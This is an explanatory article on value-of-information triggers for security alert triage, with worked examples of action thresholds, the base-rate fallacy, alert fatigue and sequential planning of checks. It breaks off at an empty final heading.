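# When to call an expensive detector or a human analyst: value of information and alert overload

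## What is a value-of-information trigger, and how is it supposed to relieve alert overload?

A value-of-information trigger is a rule for deciding when a suspicious event deserves a closer and more expensive look. Monitoring systems in hospitals, banks and company networks work in roughly the same way. A cheap detector watches everything and raises an alert when an event may be harmful. A costly check is then needed to find out whether it is. That check may be a slower and better detector, or an investigation by an AI agent or a trained person. Detectors raise more alerts than people can examine, and most are false.

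With such a trigger, a program called the controller acts on each alert, dismisses it, or requests a check from an expensive detector or a human analyst. It requests the check only when the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the money or time the check would take. This appeals to overloaded teams because analysts would see only the alerts on which their time makes a difference.

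### From detector to decision

A company's security operations centre is the team that watches its network for attackers. Detection tools send their alerts to a central system, and analysts go through the queue and decide which ones to investigate. One common kind is the "impossible travel" alert, which a detector raises when one account logs in from two cities too close together in time for anyone to have made the trip. For *Cry Wolf*, Roden and Layman (2020) built a set of 73 of these alerts from real examples at the University of North Carolina, Wilmington.

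Plenty of innocent behaviour sets it off. A user may be on a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a server elsewhere, or a traveller's phone may still connect through its home carrier while they work on a computer abroad. One alert in the set has logins from Miami and London 54 minutes apart, and another has logins from Seattle and Moscow an hour and three quarters apart. Based on place and time alone, both look impossible for one person. An analyst who opens the first alert sees that the Miami logins came through a mobile carrier and the London ones through an ordinary internet provider. That fits one person with a phone and a computer, so the analyst closes the alert. In the second, the logins from both cities came through ordinary providers and the estimated likelihood of a VPN is zero, so the analyst escalates the alert because two people are probably using one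 password.

An AI agent can do some of this investigation. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) started with an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and gave a language model access to half an hour of logs. The first call to the model chose which prepared database queries to run and which words to search for. The second summarised the results, and the last returned a verdict of malicious, benign, uncertain, or in need of further investigation. If further investigation was needed, the loop ran once more. A hundred investigations cost less than ten dollars with each of the commercial models they tried. In a working security centre, a person would presumably still have to handle the alerts marked "uncertain".

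Many centres already have a controller of a simpler sort. In risk-based alerting, the subject of Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, alerts add to a risk score for a machine or a user, and an analyst looks only when the score passes a fixed line. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic might each go unexamined, but not if they all turn up on one computer within a day. A value-of-information trigger works on a different quantity. Suppose the evidence already makes an attack 99% likely. That alert goes to the top of any list that ranks by risk, yet the centre will cut off the attacker's access whatever the analyst reports, so the check adds little to that decision. (It may add a good deal to others, such as which machines to rebuild.)

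### Why most alerts are false

The *base rate* is the share of all events that are harmful. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful events it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless events it clears. The false-positive rate is 100% minus the specificity.

Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms set the limit on what an intrusion detector can do, because intrusions are so rare. The 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gives the example of a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. The site has two intrusions a day, each leaving ten records, so 20 of the million records come from intrusions. Suppose the site uses a detector that seems excellent, with a sensitivity of 99% and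 a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 19.8 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,980 | 999,980 |

The detector raises about 1,020 alerts, and about 20 of them are real: 19.8 divided by 1,019.8, or just under 2%. The general formula, an application of Bayes' theorem, is

share of alerts that are real = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate).

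Axelsson bundles ten records into one event, which gives 2 real alerts against 100 false ones and the same 2%.

Raising the detector's sensitivity from 70% to 100% only increases the share of alerts that are real from 1.4% to about 2%. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more. If it fell a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000, the site would get about ten false alerts a day, and two thirds of its alerts would be real. Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of detectors and found that a few came close, but several had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

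His inputs were assumptions, and the proportion can be much worse. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were related to real attacks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) repeats his calculation with data volumes from 2011 and finds that every shift would need more than 37,000 analysts, which mostly shows that nobody could look at everything.

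Statisticians call the probability of harm before a piece of evidence the *prior* and the probability after it the *posterior*. In the example, the prior is 1 in 50,000 and the posterior is about 1 in 50. The alert is strong evidence because it multiplies the probability almost a thousandfold, but the event is still very probably harmless. Axelsson compares this to a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both the sick and the healthy, for a disease that only 1 person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill.

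A costly check updates the probability of harm again, starting from the 2% among the detector's alerts. If the check recognises 90% of the real alerts and clears 95% of the false ones, about 68 of the 1,020 alerts still look suspicious afterwards, and about 18 of those are real. The probability of harm rises to 26% for these alerts and falls to 0.2% for the cleared ones, which include about two real alerts. The check's accuracy figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that it is no more likely to go wrong on the events that fooled the detector.

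Whether 2% or 26% is enough to act on depends on what the mistakes cost. The *expected loss* of a choice is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose the day's 1,020 alerts are all impossible-travel alerts at a large employer. Dismissing a real one costs $20,000 on average, and locking an innocent user's account costs $200. At a probability of 2%, dismissing an alert has an expected loss of nearly $400 and locking the account about $196, so locking is cheaper. The two choices break even at a probability just under 1%, the *action threshold*.

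Locking every account costs $200,000 a day in needless lockouts, and dismissing every alert costs almost twice that in attacks. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. After the check, the centre can lock the accounts at 26% and leave alone the ones at 0.2%.

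### Alert load and alert fatigue

*Alert load* is the number of alerts that reach people, or the hours people spend on them. *Alert fatigue* is the decline in people's attention and judgement caused by too many alerts, especially false ones. Writers on security often conflate the two. Eilertsen and colleagues use "alert fatigue" to describe analysts being able to get to only some of their alerts, which is a matter of load and staffing. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) uses the term to mean reduced responsiveness. Uetz and colleagues use it for the tendency of overwhelmed analysts to miss actual attacks, which can happen because they judge an attack badly or because they never open the alert.

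Ndichu and colleagues offer something that a centre could measure. They define three quantities:

- the false-positive rate, which in their formula is the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious;
- the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision;
- the decline in decision quality, which is analysts' accuracy at the start of a shift minus their accuracy at a later hour.

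Alert fatigue, on their account, emerges when at least one of these measures exceeds what the site tolerates. That definition is practical, but it covers much more than tired people. On one company network that Uetz and colleagues recorded, a single detection tool raised 15,060 alerts in a week. Two analysts who inherited that queue would have a very high uninvestigated rate on their first morning, before either had time to lose concentration. A high false-positive rate may come from poor training. (Elsewhere, the survey also uses "false positive" to mean a harmless event that a detector flagged, whatever the analyst later decided.) The decline in decision quality is the only one of these measures that tracks a change in people, and even a drop in accuracy over a night shift might be due to the hour. To show that alerts cause the decline, researchers would have to vary the alerts and measure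 the effect.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and counted 27 different ways of measuring alarm fatigue, most of them questionnaires. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two mechanisms of alert fatigue. In cognitive overload, people lack the time or mental capacity to tell useful alerts from useless ones. In desensitization, people respond less to an alert because they have seen it so often.

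They looked for both in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. If clinicians had become desensitized, their responses to six newly introduced reminders should have faded over the months, but they did not. The study is observational, so clinicians with many reminders per visit may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that a heavy workload and a heavy load of alerts have separate effects.

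Low fatigue can also be a bad sign. One hospital worker quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff did not rely on the record system's alerts because they were ineffective, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

### The argument in four steps

The case for a value-of-information trigger as a remedy for alert overload runs like this:

1. A check is worth only the improvement it brings to the decision.
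2. The controller should buy a check only when that improvement exceeds its cost.
3. Fewer checks will then reach people.
4. People with fewer alerts will judge better.

Steps 1 and 2 are decision theory, and anyone who wants the lowest expected loss and has the right probabilities and loss values should accept them. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI assistants that must choose between acting on an unclear request and interrupting the user. The assistant asks only if the expected gain from an answer outweighs the user's mental effort in answering. Security systems often leave out this effort. Of the 11 alert-analysis systems that *After the Breach* (2024) examines, only one treats the analyst's time as a parameter.

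Steps 3 and 4 are empirical claims that do not follow from steps 1 and 2. The purchase rule does not limit the number of purchases. With the invented losses above, the check is worth well over $100 per alert, so if an analyst performs it for $50, the controller will send all 1,020 alerts to the analyst. If an AI agent performs it instead, people may see only the 68 alerts that still look suspicious, a fifteenth as many with the same trigger.

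How much relief a trigger brings also depends on whether analysts were already leaving alerts unopened. Analysts who can review 200 alerts a day, and have been leaving the rest unopened, will be just as busy when a trigger selects 400 for them, though they may well catch more attacks. Uetz and colleagues note that a centre can use better sorting to find more attacks in the same hours or to find the same number in fewer hours, and only the second use reduces the workload.

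Tests of gates in front of AI models suggest how few calls a trigger might avoid. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) tests small, fast models that decide whether to call a larger language model, which answers questions from retrieved documents. The gate should skip the call when the documents are irrelevant. When the gates were allowed to skip 5% of the necessary calls by mistake, one skipped only 8% of all calls and another 20%. A perfect gate could have skipped at most 58%, because the rest were necessary. These gates limit the use of a machine's time rather than a person's, and they do not calculate the value of information, but the share of cases that need the call would limit a trigger in the same way.

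Researchers tend to assume that people with fewer alerts judge better. Uetz and colleagues write that greater efficiency is "likely" to reduce alert fatigue, but their experiments measure how well a program ranks alerts and don't involve analysts. Axelsson believed that if only a small share of alerts were real, a security officer would learn to ignore all of them, even with time to investigate every one. He acknowledged that nobody had run experiments on this in intrusion detection, and he relied on research about operators in power stations and paper mills.

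His claim also concerns a different quantity from step 4, the proportion of alerts that are false rather than the number of alerts. A controller can change the number without changing the proportion. Dismissing half the queue at random, for example, would halve the number of alerts but leave 98% of the remainder false. A good trigger will do better than that, but it may do so by settling the clear cases automatically and passing on the ambiguous ones. Those probably take longer to investigate, so an analyst with half as many alerts could still have just as much work.

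## When is one more check worth its price?

In step 2 of that argument, the controller compares the price of a check with how much it would improve the decision. The method comes from business statistics. Raiffa and Schlaifer wrote *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) for people who must choose under uncertainty but can pay for an experiment first, such as a buyer who could test a sample of parts before accepting the whole lot. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard worked out what a construction company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal the lowest competing bid.

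For an alert, the calculation goes like this:

1. Work out the expected loss of each action on the present evidence, and take the smallest.
2. For each result the check might give, update the probability of harm, find the best action at that new probability, and note its expected loss.
3. Average the losses from step 2, weighting each by how likely the result is.
4. Subtract that average from the loss in step 1.

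The difference is the *value of information*. Subtracting the price of the check gives its *net value*, and the controller runs the check if the net value is above zero. The controller has to decide before it has the result, so the third step averages over all the results the check could return.

In symbols, let L(a, s) be the loss from action a when the true state of affairs is s (here, attack or no attack), let z be the result of the check, and let E stand for an average weighted by probability. Then

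value of perfect information = minₐ E[L(a, s)] − E[minₐ L(a, s)]

value of imperfect information = minₐ E[L(a, s)] − E[minₐ E[L(a, s) | z]]

Both formulas start from the loss of the best action now. A perfect check lets the decision-maker pick the best action for each true state. An imperfect check only lets them pick the best action for each result, and a positive result can come from an attack or a harmless event. Raiffa and Schlaifer call the value of a perfect check the expected value of perfect information, the value of an imperfect check the expected value of sample information, and the net value the expected net gain of sampling.

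The value of information is never negative, because the decision-maker can ignore the result. It never exceeds the value of perfect information, and it is zero when no result would change the action, as with the alert that is already 99% likely to be an attack.

Raiffa and Schlaifer explain that simple subtraction works only if the losses from the decision and the cost of the check are in the same unit, and each extra unit matters as much as the last. The unit need not be money. A clinic director deciding whether to adopt a new drug might use patients cured to measure both the payoff of the decision and the cost of first experimenting on some patients. If an action also brings an administrative nuisance, Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest pricing it at whatever the decision-maker would pay to avoid it. A security centre has to price its analysts' time in a similar way.

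### A worked example

Suppose that missing an attack costs a company $10,000 on average and that needlessly cutting a machine off from the network costs $500. Containing a real attack counts as a loss of zero, and so does dismissing a harmless alert. (These figures, like those for the two checks below, are invented.)

Containing a real attack is assigned a zero, even though the company may still have to rebuild a laptop, because the figures measure *opportunity loss*. Raiffa and Schlaifer use this term for the gap between the outcome of the chosen action and the outcome of the best action available in the same circumstances. Containment therefore has no opportunity loss when it is the best response to an attack, whatever the clean-up costs. Measuring losses this way makes the figures easier to estimate, because any cost that arises under both actions drops out. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's example,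 a shop cannot tell how much of its purchasing and bookkeeping cost belongs to one order, but it can tell what it loses by ordering too much or too little.

Let p be the probability that the alert is an attack, given everything the controller knows before buying a check. Dismissing the alert has an expected loss of $10,000 × p, and containing the machine has an expected loss of $500 × (1 − p). The two are equal when

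p = 500 ÷ (500 + 10,000) = 4.8%,

which is the action threshold.

The company can buy either of two checks. An expensive detector has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and costs $5 per alert. An analyst has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and costs $40.

Without the detector, the controller dismisses an alert that has a 1% chance of being an attack, at an expected loss of $100. If it runs the detector, the result is positive 2.93% of the time (0.95% from attacks and 1.98% from harmless events). A positive result raises the probability of an attack to 32%, well above the threshold, so the controller contains the machine at an expected loss of $338. A negative result, which occurs the other 97.07% of the time, lowers the probability to about 0.05%, so the controller dismisses the alert at an expected loss of roughly $5. The weighted average of the two losses is $14.90. The detector's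 value is therefore $100 − $14.90 = $85.10, and its net value after subtracting its $5 price is $80.10.

The same calculation at other probabilities gives the following values, before subtracting the price of the check.

| Probability of attack | Best action now | Expected loss now | Value of the detector | Value of the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | Dismiss | $5 | $0 | $0 |
| 1% | Dismiss | $100 | $85 | $85 |
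| 4.8% | Either | $476 | $443 | $424 |
| 10% | Contain | $450 | $391 | $346 |
| 40% | Contain | $300 | $94 | $0 |
| 50% | Contain | $250 | $0 | $0 |

With perfect information the company would make neither mistake, so in this example the expected loss now is also the value of perfect information.

At every probability where at least one check has positive net value, the detector's net value is higher than the analyst's, so a controller limited to one check would never call the analyst. An analyst's review may still be worthwhile after the detector has reported, and the next section covers such sequences of checks. In this section, the analyst's figures apply to a centre that has no expensive detector.

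### Where each check pays

Below the action threshold, a check can only help by turning a dismissal into a containment. It saves the loss from the attacks it catches and adds the cost of the machines it wrongly flags:

value = p × sensitivity × $10,000 − (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × $500.

Above the threshold the company would contain the machine anyway, and a check can only help by calling off a needless containment. It saves $500 for each harmless event it clears, but each attack it wrongly clears costs $10,000:

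value = (1 − p) × specificity × $500 − p × (1 − sensitivity) × $10,000.

Where either formula gives a negative number, the best response is to ignore the result, and the value is zero.

We find the ends of the range by setting each value equal to the price. For the detector, the lower limit solves $9,500p − $10(1 − p) = $5, which gives 0.16%, and the upper limit solves $490(1 − p) − $500p = $5, which gives 49%. The same method gives limits of 0.5% and 30% for the analyst. Outside its range, a check costs more than it is worth, so the controller should act on the evidence it already has.

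The detector's price only partly determines the lowest attack probability at which it is worth running. If an alert has a 0.05% chance of being an attack, a positive result raises that probability more than fortyfold, but only to 2.3%, which is still below the threshold for containing the machine. Containment would then have an expected loss of $488, against $232 for dismissing the alert. The controller would dismiss the alert whatever the result, so it should not run even a free detector. Asking the analyst would not help either, because an alert the analyst calls malicious would still have only a 4.3% chance of being an attack. A free detector would be worth running from about 0.11%, not far below the 0.16% at which the detector is worth its $5 price. Its 2% false-positive rate is the main reason not to run it on the least suspicious alerts.

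Something similar happens at the top of the range. If an alert has a 40% chance of being an attack and the analyst clears it, the chance is still 6.3%, because the analyst misses one attack in ten. That is above the threshold, so the company should contain the machine anyway. The detector misses only one attack in twenty, so if it clears the same alert, the chance falls to 3.3%, which is low enough to dismiss. The detector's check is therefore worth $94 at 40%, while the analyst's more expensive check is worth nothing.

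Few centres would pay an analyst for an opinion and then overrule it. In practice, the analyst's verdict usually *is* the decision. If the company followed the analyst at 40%, its expected loss would rise from $300 to $403, plus the $40 fee. Information never has a negative value for someone who weighs it properly against what they already knew, but a centre that obeys every verdict has no such protection. (A good analyst might take the 40% into account before giving a verdict. The fixed sensitivity and specificity assume that they judge every alert by the same standard.)

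### The limit set by perfect information

The value of perfect information is much easier to calculate than the value of a real check because it doesn't depend on the check's accuracy. Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend calculating it first. Information is never worth more than the expected opportunity loss of deciding immediately. In the example, this rules out a $40 review for alerts below 0.4%, where the expected loss from dismissing is under $40, and for alerts above 92%, where the expected loss from containing is under $40. The lower cutoff is close to the analyst's true limit of 0.5%, but the upper one is of little help because reviews stop being worth $40 at 30%.

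A check that passes this test may still be a bad purchase. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) describes an oil company deciding whether to drill a well. The company expects the well to be worth $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million, so it has a 69% chance of making money. Perfect knowledge of the well's value would be worth just under $4 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value.

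For a company that cares only about expected profit, the survey is worth about $0.84 million, less than half its $2 million price. That price is half the value of perfect information, but a survey with a correlation of 0.5 is worth much less than half as much as perfect information. The company already favours drilling, and by the figures in the example a survey this weak would change its decision only about one time in six. The survey would be worth buying only if the correlation were above 0.7. Bickel also models caution about large losses, which raises the survey's value to $1.26 million, still well short of its price.

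A security centre could easily make the same mistake with the alert at 40%. An analyst's review of that alert is worth nothing, but it looks like a bargain because the analyst charges $40 and certainty would be worth $300.

### Why a better trigger can mean more reviews

The trigger minimises expected loss, including the price of reviews. It does not minimise the number of reviews, since reducing expected loss can require more of them.

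Suppose the company finds that it has underestimated its losses and that a missed attack costs $100,000, with everything else unchanged. The action threshold falls from 4.8% to 0.5%, and the analyst's range moves from 0.5%–30% to 0.05%–4.3%. The controller now contains the machine immediately for some alerts that it used to send for review, and it sends for review some that it used to dismiss. The effect on the analysts' workload depends on how many alerts are in each group. Most alerts are probably harmless, so the second group is usually far larger.

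In an invented case, a centre has analysts but no expensive detector. Its queue holds 1,000 alerts, of which about 20 are real attacks, close to the 2% in Axelsson's example.

| Alerts | Probability of attack | If a miss costs $10,000 | If a miss costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.1% | Dismiss | Review |
| 300 | 1% | Review | Review |
| 80 | 10% | Review | Contain |
| 20 | 40% | Contain | Contain |
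| **Reviews** | | **380** | **900** |

The controller is right to more than double the analysts' workload. If most alerts in the queue had been at 10%, the same change in losses would have reduced the number of reviews.

Adopting the trigger can also increase the number of reviews when the cost of each error stays the same. Suppose that a miss costs $10,000 and that the centre has been reviewing the 100 alerts with a probability of at least 10% and dismissing the rest. The trigger drops the 20 reviews at 40%, which could not change the decision, and adds the 300 at 1%, each with a net value of $45. The number of reviews rises from 100 to 380, but the expected loss on the whole queue, including the cost of reviews, falls from about $54,400 to about $40,000, even if the centre was already making the best decision after every review. A centre that had been reviewing all 1,000 alerts would also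 lower its expected loss, but with fewer reviews.

Cheaper reviews have a similar effect. If better tools halved the price of a review to $20, the analyst's lower limit would fall from 0.5% to 0.28%, and alerts between those two values would start to reach the analyst. Total review time might not fall, even though each review would take less time.

The calculation is sound for a fixed price of $40 per review, but that price is wrong if analysts have no time for 380 reviews, because each extra review then delays or displaces another. A later section covers analyst costs that rise as the queue grows.

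### Why uncertainty is the wrong guide

The alerts that the controller is least sure about are not necessarily the best ones to send to people. With two possible states, uncertainty is greatest at 50%, but in the worked example neither check is worth anything at that probability. A negative result from the detector lowers the probability from 50% to 4.9%, which is still just above the action threshold, so the company contains the machine either way. Both checks are worth most at 4.8%, where the controller is already 95% sure that the alert is harmless.

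A more careful rule, choosing the check that *removes* the most uncertainty, fails in the same way. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and zero for a certainty. For an alert at 50%, the detector would cut the entropy from 1 bit to about 0.21 on average. For an alert at 4.8%, it would cut the entropy only from 0.28 bits to 0.08. The first reduction is about four times as large but worth nothing, while the second is worth $443, because entropy doesn't measure what mistakes cost. If a missed attack and a needless containment both cost $500, the action threshold would be 50%, and the most uncertain alerts would also be the ones most worth checking.

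Bickel reports several general proofs that, in a choice between two actions, information is worth most when the decision-maker is indifferent between them. The proofs limit how the probabilities may vary from one case to the next, so they do not cover every problem. He also cites a 1974 result that greater initial uncertainty does not necessarily make information more valuable, though it can. If the oil company were surer of its well, with a standard deviation of $10 million instead of $20 million, the survey would be worth only about 5% as much as perfect information instead of 21%, because bad news would be even less likely to change the decision to drill. The value of information depends on how likely it is to move the decision-maker across the point of indifference, and how much the change of action then saves.

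When missed attacks are the more harmful mistake, that point lies at a low probability, and so do the alerts most worth checking. Shojaeighadikolaei, Xu and Paarporn (2025) use a different model in *Optimizing Preventive and Reactive Defense Resource Allocation with Uncertain Sensor Signals* and reach a similar-sounding conclusion, that sensors are worth most against threats that are "weak but plausible".

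In this model, a defender has a fixed budget to protect a set of computers. It spends part of the budget on prevention, which makes attacks less likely to succeed. A sensor on each computer then reports, with some error, whether an attacker has got in. The defender uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability that each computer is compromised, then divides the remaining budget among the computers for clean-up. A compromised computer costs money until it is cleaned up, and spending more on its clean-up shortens that time. The value of sensing is the percentage by which having sensors reduces the expected cost.

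Without sensors, the defender spends most of its clean-up money on the computers most likely to be compromised, so recovery is slow if an attacker gets into one of the others. A perfect sensor would reveal the break-in, and the defender could move money to that computer. The sensor helps little when a break-in is almost impossible, because there is rarely one to detect, or when it is almost certain, because the defender has already set the money aside. In calculations with two computers and perfect sensors, the percentage saved was highest when one computer had about a 10% chance of being compromised, and fell at lower and higher probabilities.

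That numerical result is more reliable than the accompanying theorem, which contradicts itself. According to the theorem, the saving rises infinitely steeply as the probability increases from zero, yet falls at every probability above zero. The peak near 10% is consistent with the first property but not the second.

A percentage saving also can't be compared directly with the price of a check; the controller needs the saving in money. In Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues' model, the expected cost without sensors grows as a break-in becomes more likely, so the saving in money is still growing where the percentage saved is highest, and it must peak at a higher break-in probability. Shojaeighadikolaei and colleagues contrast their finding with earlier game-theory models, in which information is worth most against strong or well-targeted opponents.

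A security centre therefore can't use the 10% to decide where to send its analysts. The defender in that model divides a budget and never makes a yes-or-no choice about a single alert, so it has no action threshold. In the worked example, the most valuable alerts to check are at 4.8% when a miss costs $10,000 and at 0.5% when it costs $100,000. In both models, a defender can lose a good deal by neglecting unlikely threats, and a check can recover some of that loss if its result is strong enough to change what the defender does.

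## How should a controller choose among several checks and decide when to stop?

A controller with several checks to choose from can repeat the single-check calculation after every result. The usual loop goes like this:

1. Start with a belief. For an alert, this is the probability p of an attack, given all the evidence so far.
2. For each unused check, calculate the value of information at that probability and subtract the price.
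3. If the highest net value is above zero, buy that check and update p with the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no remaining check has a positive net value.
5. Act on the alert if p is above the action threshold, and dismiss it otherwise.

The company from the previous section has a $5 detector, a $40 analyst and an action threshold of 4.8%. An alert arrives with a 0.3% chance, p, of being an attack. Running the detector is worth about $19 and the analyst's review $22, so only the detector is worth buying at this point. Nearly 98% of the time, the detector clears the alert, which lowers p to 0.02%, and the controller dismisses the alert. If the detector flags the alert, p rises to 12.5%. The analyst's review is now worth $308, so the controller buys that too. If the analyst's verdict is "malicious", p rises to 93% and the controller contains the machine. If it is "benign", p falls to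 1.4% and the controller dismisses the alert.

Updating is easiest with odds, the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack. An attack is 47.5 times as likely as a harmless event to produce a positive detector result (95% ÷ 2%), so a positive result multiplies the odds by 47.5, the *likelihood ratio*. The analyst's "malicious" verdict multiplies the odds by another 90 (90% ÷ 1%). Multiplying by both ratios is correct only if the checks err independently given the truth. Among harmless alerts, the ones that fool the detector must be no more likely than the others to fool the analyst, and the same must hold for attacks.

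### Why the one-step rule stops too early

Step 2 values each check as if the controller had to decide immediately afterwards. Much of the literature calls this one-step rule myopic. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) points out that the loop contradicts this assumption by allowing more checks before the decision.

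The contradiction causes harm when the probability is 0.12%, though it did not at 0.3%. At 0.12%, the detector costs $5 but is worth $1.41, and the analyst costs $40 but is worth $5.81, so a controller following the one-step rule uses neither and dismisses the alert. However, a positive result from the detector would raise the probability to 5.4%, at which point the analyst's review is worth about $414.

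| Part of the plan | Expected gain per alert |
|---|---|
| Detector alone: $1.41 − $5 | −$3.59 |
| Analyst after a positive result: 2.1% × ($414 − $40) | +$7.90 |
| **Both steps** | **+$4.32** |

For 1,000 such alerts, dismissing them all has an expected loss of $12,000. The two-step plan costs about $7,700: $5,000 for the detector, $840 for 21 analyst reviews and $1,840 for the remaining mistakes. The one-step rule would have sent the analyst none of these alerts, so better planning increases the analyst's alert load here.

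If an analyst can review the alert after the detector runs, the detector starts to be worth its price at a probability of about 0.07%, instead of 0.16%. A free detector would also be worth a little over $3 on an alert at 0.05%. The earlier conclusion that it is useless there holds only if no review can follow.

The gain depends heavily on the assumption that the detector and the analyst make errors independently. The detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless events, and the analyst wrongly flags 1%. Suppose all the analyst's false alarms fall on events the detector also wrongly flags, perhaps because an administrator's unusual work resembles an attack. The analyst then clears only half of the detector's false alarms. Each check's overall accuracy is unchanged, but the plan loses about $0.60 per alert instead of gaining $4.32.

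*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives a case in which two checks are worthless separately but valuable together. A decision-maker must either label an item, which is equally likely to be either of two types, or decline. A correct label earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and declining scores 0. Two independent checks are each right three quarters of the time. After one check, the decision-maker is 75% sure, so labelling has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.75 = 0, the same as declining. After two checks that agree, the decision-maker is 90% sure, and labelling has an expected score of 0.6. The checks agree ten times in sixteen, and the decision-maker declines when they disagree, so the pair is worth 10/16 × 0.6 = 6/16 of a point.

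Choosing one item at a time is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible total if each new item adds less than it would have added to a smaller collection. Krause and Guestrin's example breaks that condition, so the guarantee does not cover the value of information. In a related result, Radner and Stiglitz (1984) showed that the first small amount of information can be worth nothing because it moves the belief too little to change the decision. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) shows that this depends on how one measures an amount of information, and that under one natural measure the first bit always has some value. In practice, a security centre gets information in fixed units, such as a detector run or an analyst's review, rather than in arbitrarily small amounts.

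Heckerman and colleagues propose a partial remedy. When no single check is worth its cost, the controller ranks the checks by net value, then values the first two together, the first three together, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its total cost, the controller runs the first check in it and repeats the process with the result. For large groups, Heckerman and colleagues approximate the sum of the log-likelihood ratios with a normal distribution, which avoids listing every combination of results. The method would find Krause and Guestrin's pair if the checks' costs were low enough.

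Buying both checks at the outset would not be worthwhile for the alert at 0.12%, because together they cost $45 and are worth only about $10. The two-step plan works because the controller pays the analyst only for the 2% of alerts that the detector flags. Krause and Guestrin call this a *conditional plan*, in contrast to choosing a fixed set of checks in advance.

There is little evidence on how often the one-step rule does serious harm. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which the rule made no significant difference to the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. Krause and Guestrin compared one-at-a-time choice with optimal planning for locating the edges of certain DNA regions by asking an expert about individual positions. With six questions, the optimal method had a 25% lower classification error. In their test of choosing the best hours for temperature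 readings, the two methods picked almost the same hours once many readings were allowed. Security triage may be one of the worse cases for the one-step rule, because it often puts a noisy check that uses few resources before a resource-intensive one that can settle the matter.

### Planning the whole sequence

A full plan values each check by everything that could follow it. Let C be the set of unused checks, and let V(p, C) be the lowest expected total of losses and prices still to come. Then

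V(p, C) = min { minₐ E[L(a, s)], min over c in C of ( price of c + E[V(p′, C without c)] ) }

where p′ is the probability after check c has reported. The first term is the expected loss of deciding now. The second is the cost of buying the best next check and then continuing in the best way. The controller can solve this backwards, starting from the positions in which no checks remain. The one-step rule replaces the V inside the brackets with the expected loss of deciding at p′.

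This is a simple case of a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (2026) uses the general form to model attacks on industrial control systems. A POMDP has a hidden state, a set of actions, probabilities for how each action changes the state, observations that only partly reveal the state, and a loss for each action in each state. The defender assigns a probability to each possible state and updates these probabilities after each observation. In the alert example, the hidden state never changes, because the event either was an attack or was not. A real intruder keeps advancing while the controller gathers evidence, and a POMDP can account for the harm caused by that delay.

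The difficulty is that the number of possible combinations of evidence grows exponentially with the number of checks. A check with two possible results can be unused, positive or negative, so four checks allow 3⁴ = 81 combinations and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. Krause and Guestrin note that general POMDP methods scale even worse, because their running time can grow exponentially with the number of states, which itself grows exponentially with the number of checks. They also prove that merely calculating the value of a set of checks is as hard as a class of counting problems with no known fast method, even when the checks err independently given the truth.

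They found fast exact methods for chains, in which each hidden variable depends directly only on its neighbours, such as the hourly temperatures in one room. The problem becomes intractable again with two linked chains. These results matter for a controller with many log sources, tools and agents. They should not worry a centre with one detector, one AI agent and one team of analysts, because a computer can go through a few dozen combinations instantly.

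A controller can also learn its policy from examples. *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) models the choice between a cheap language model and a more capable, expensive one as a POMDP with a limited number of steps. The learned policy minimises the cost of the calls subject to a guarantee about how often the final set of answers contains the correct one. Unlike a value-of-information trigger, it does not require a numerical loss for each kind of mistake.

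### Two problems with simple solutions

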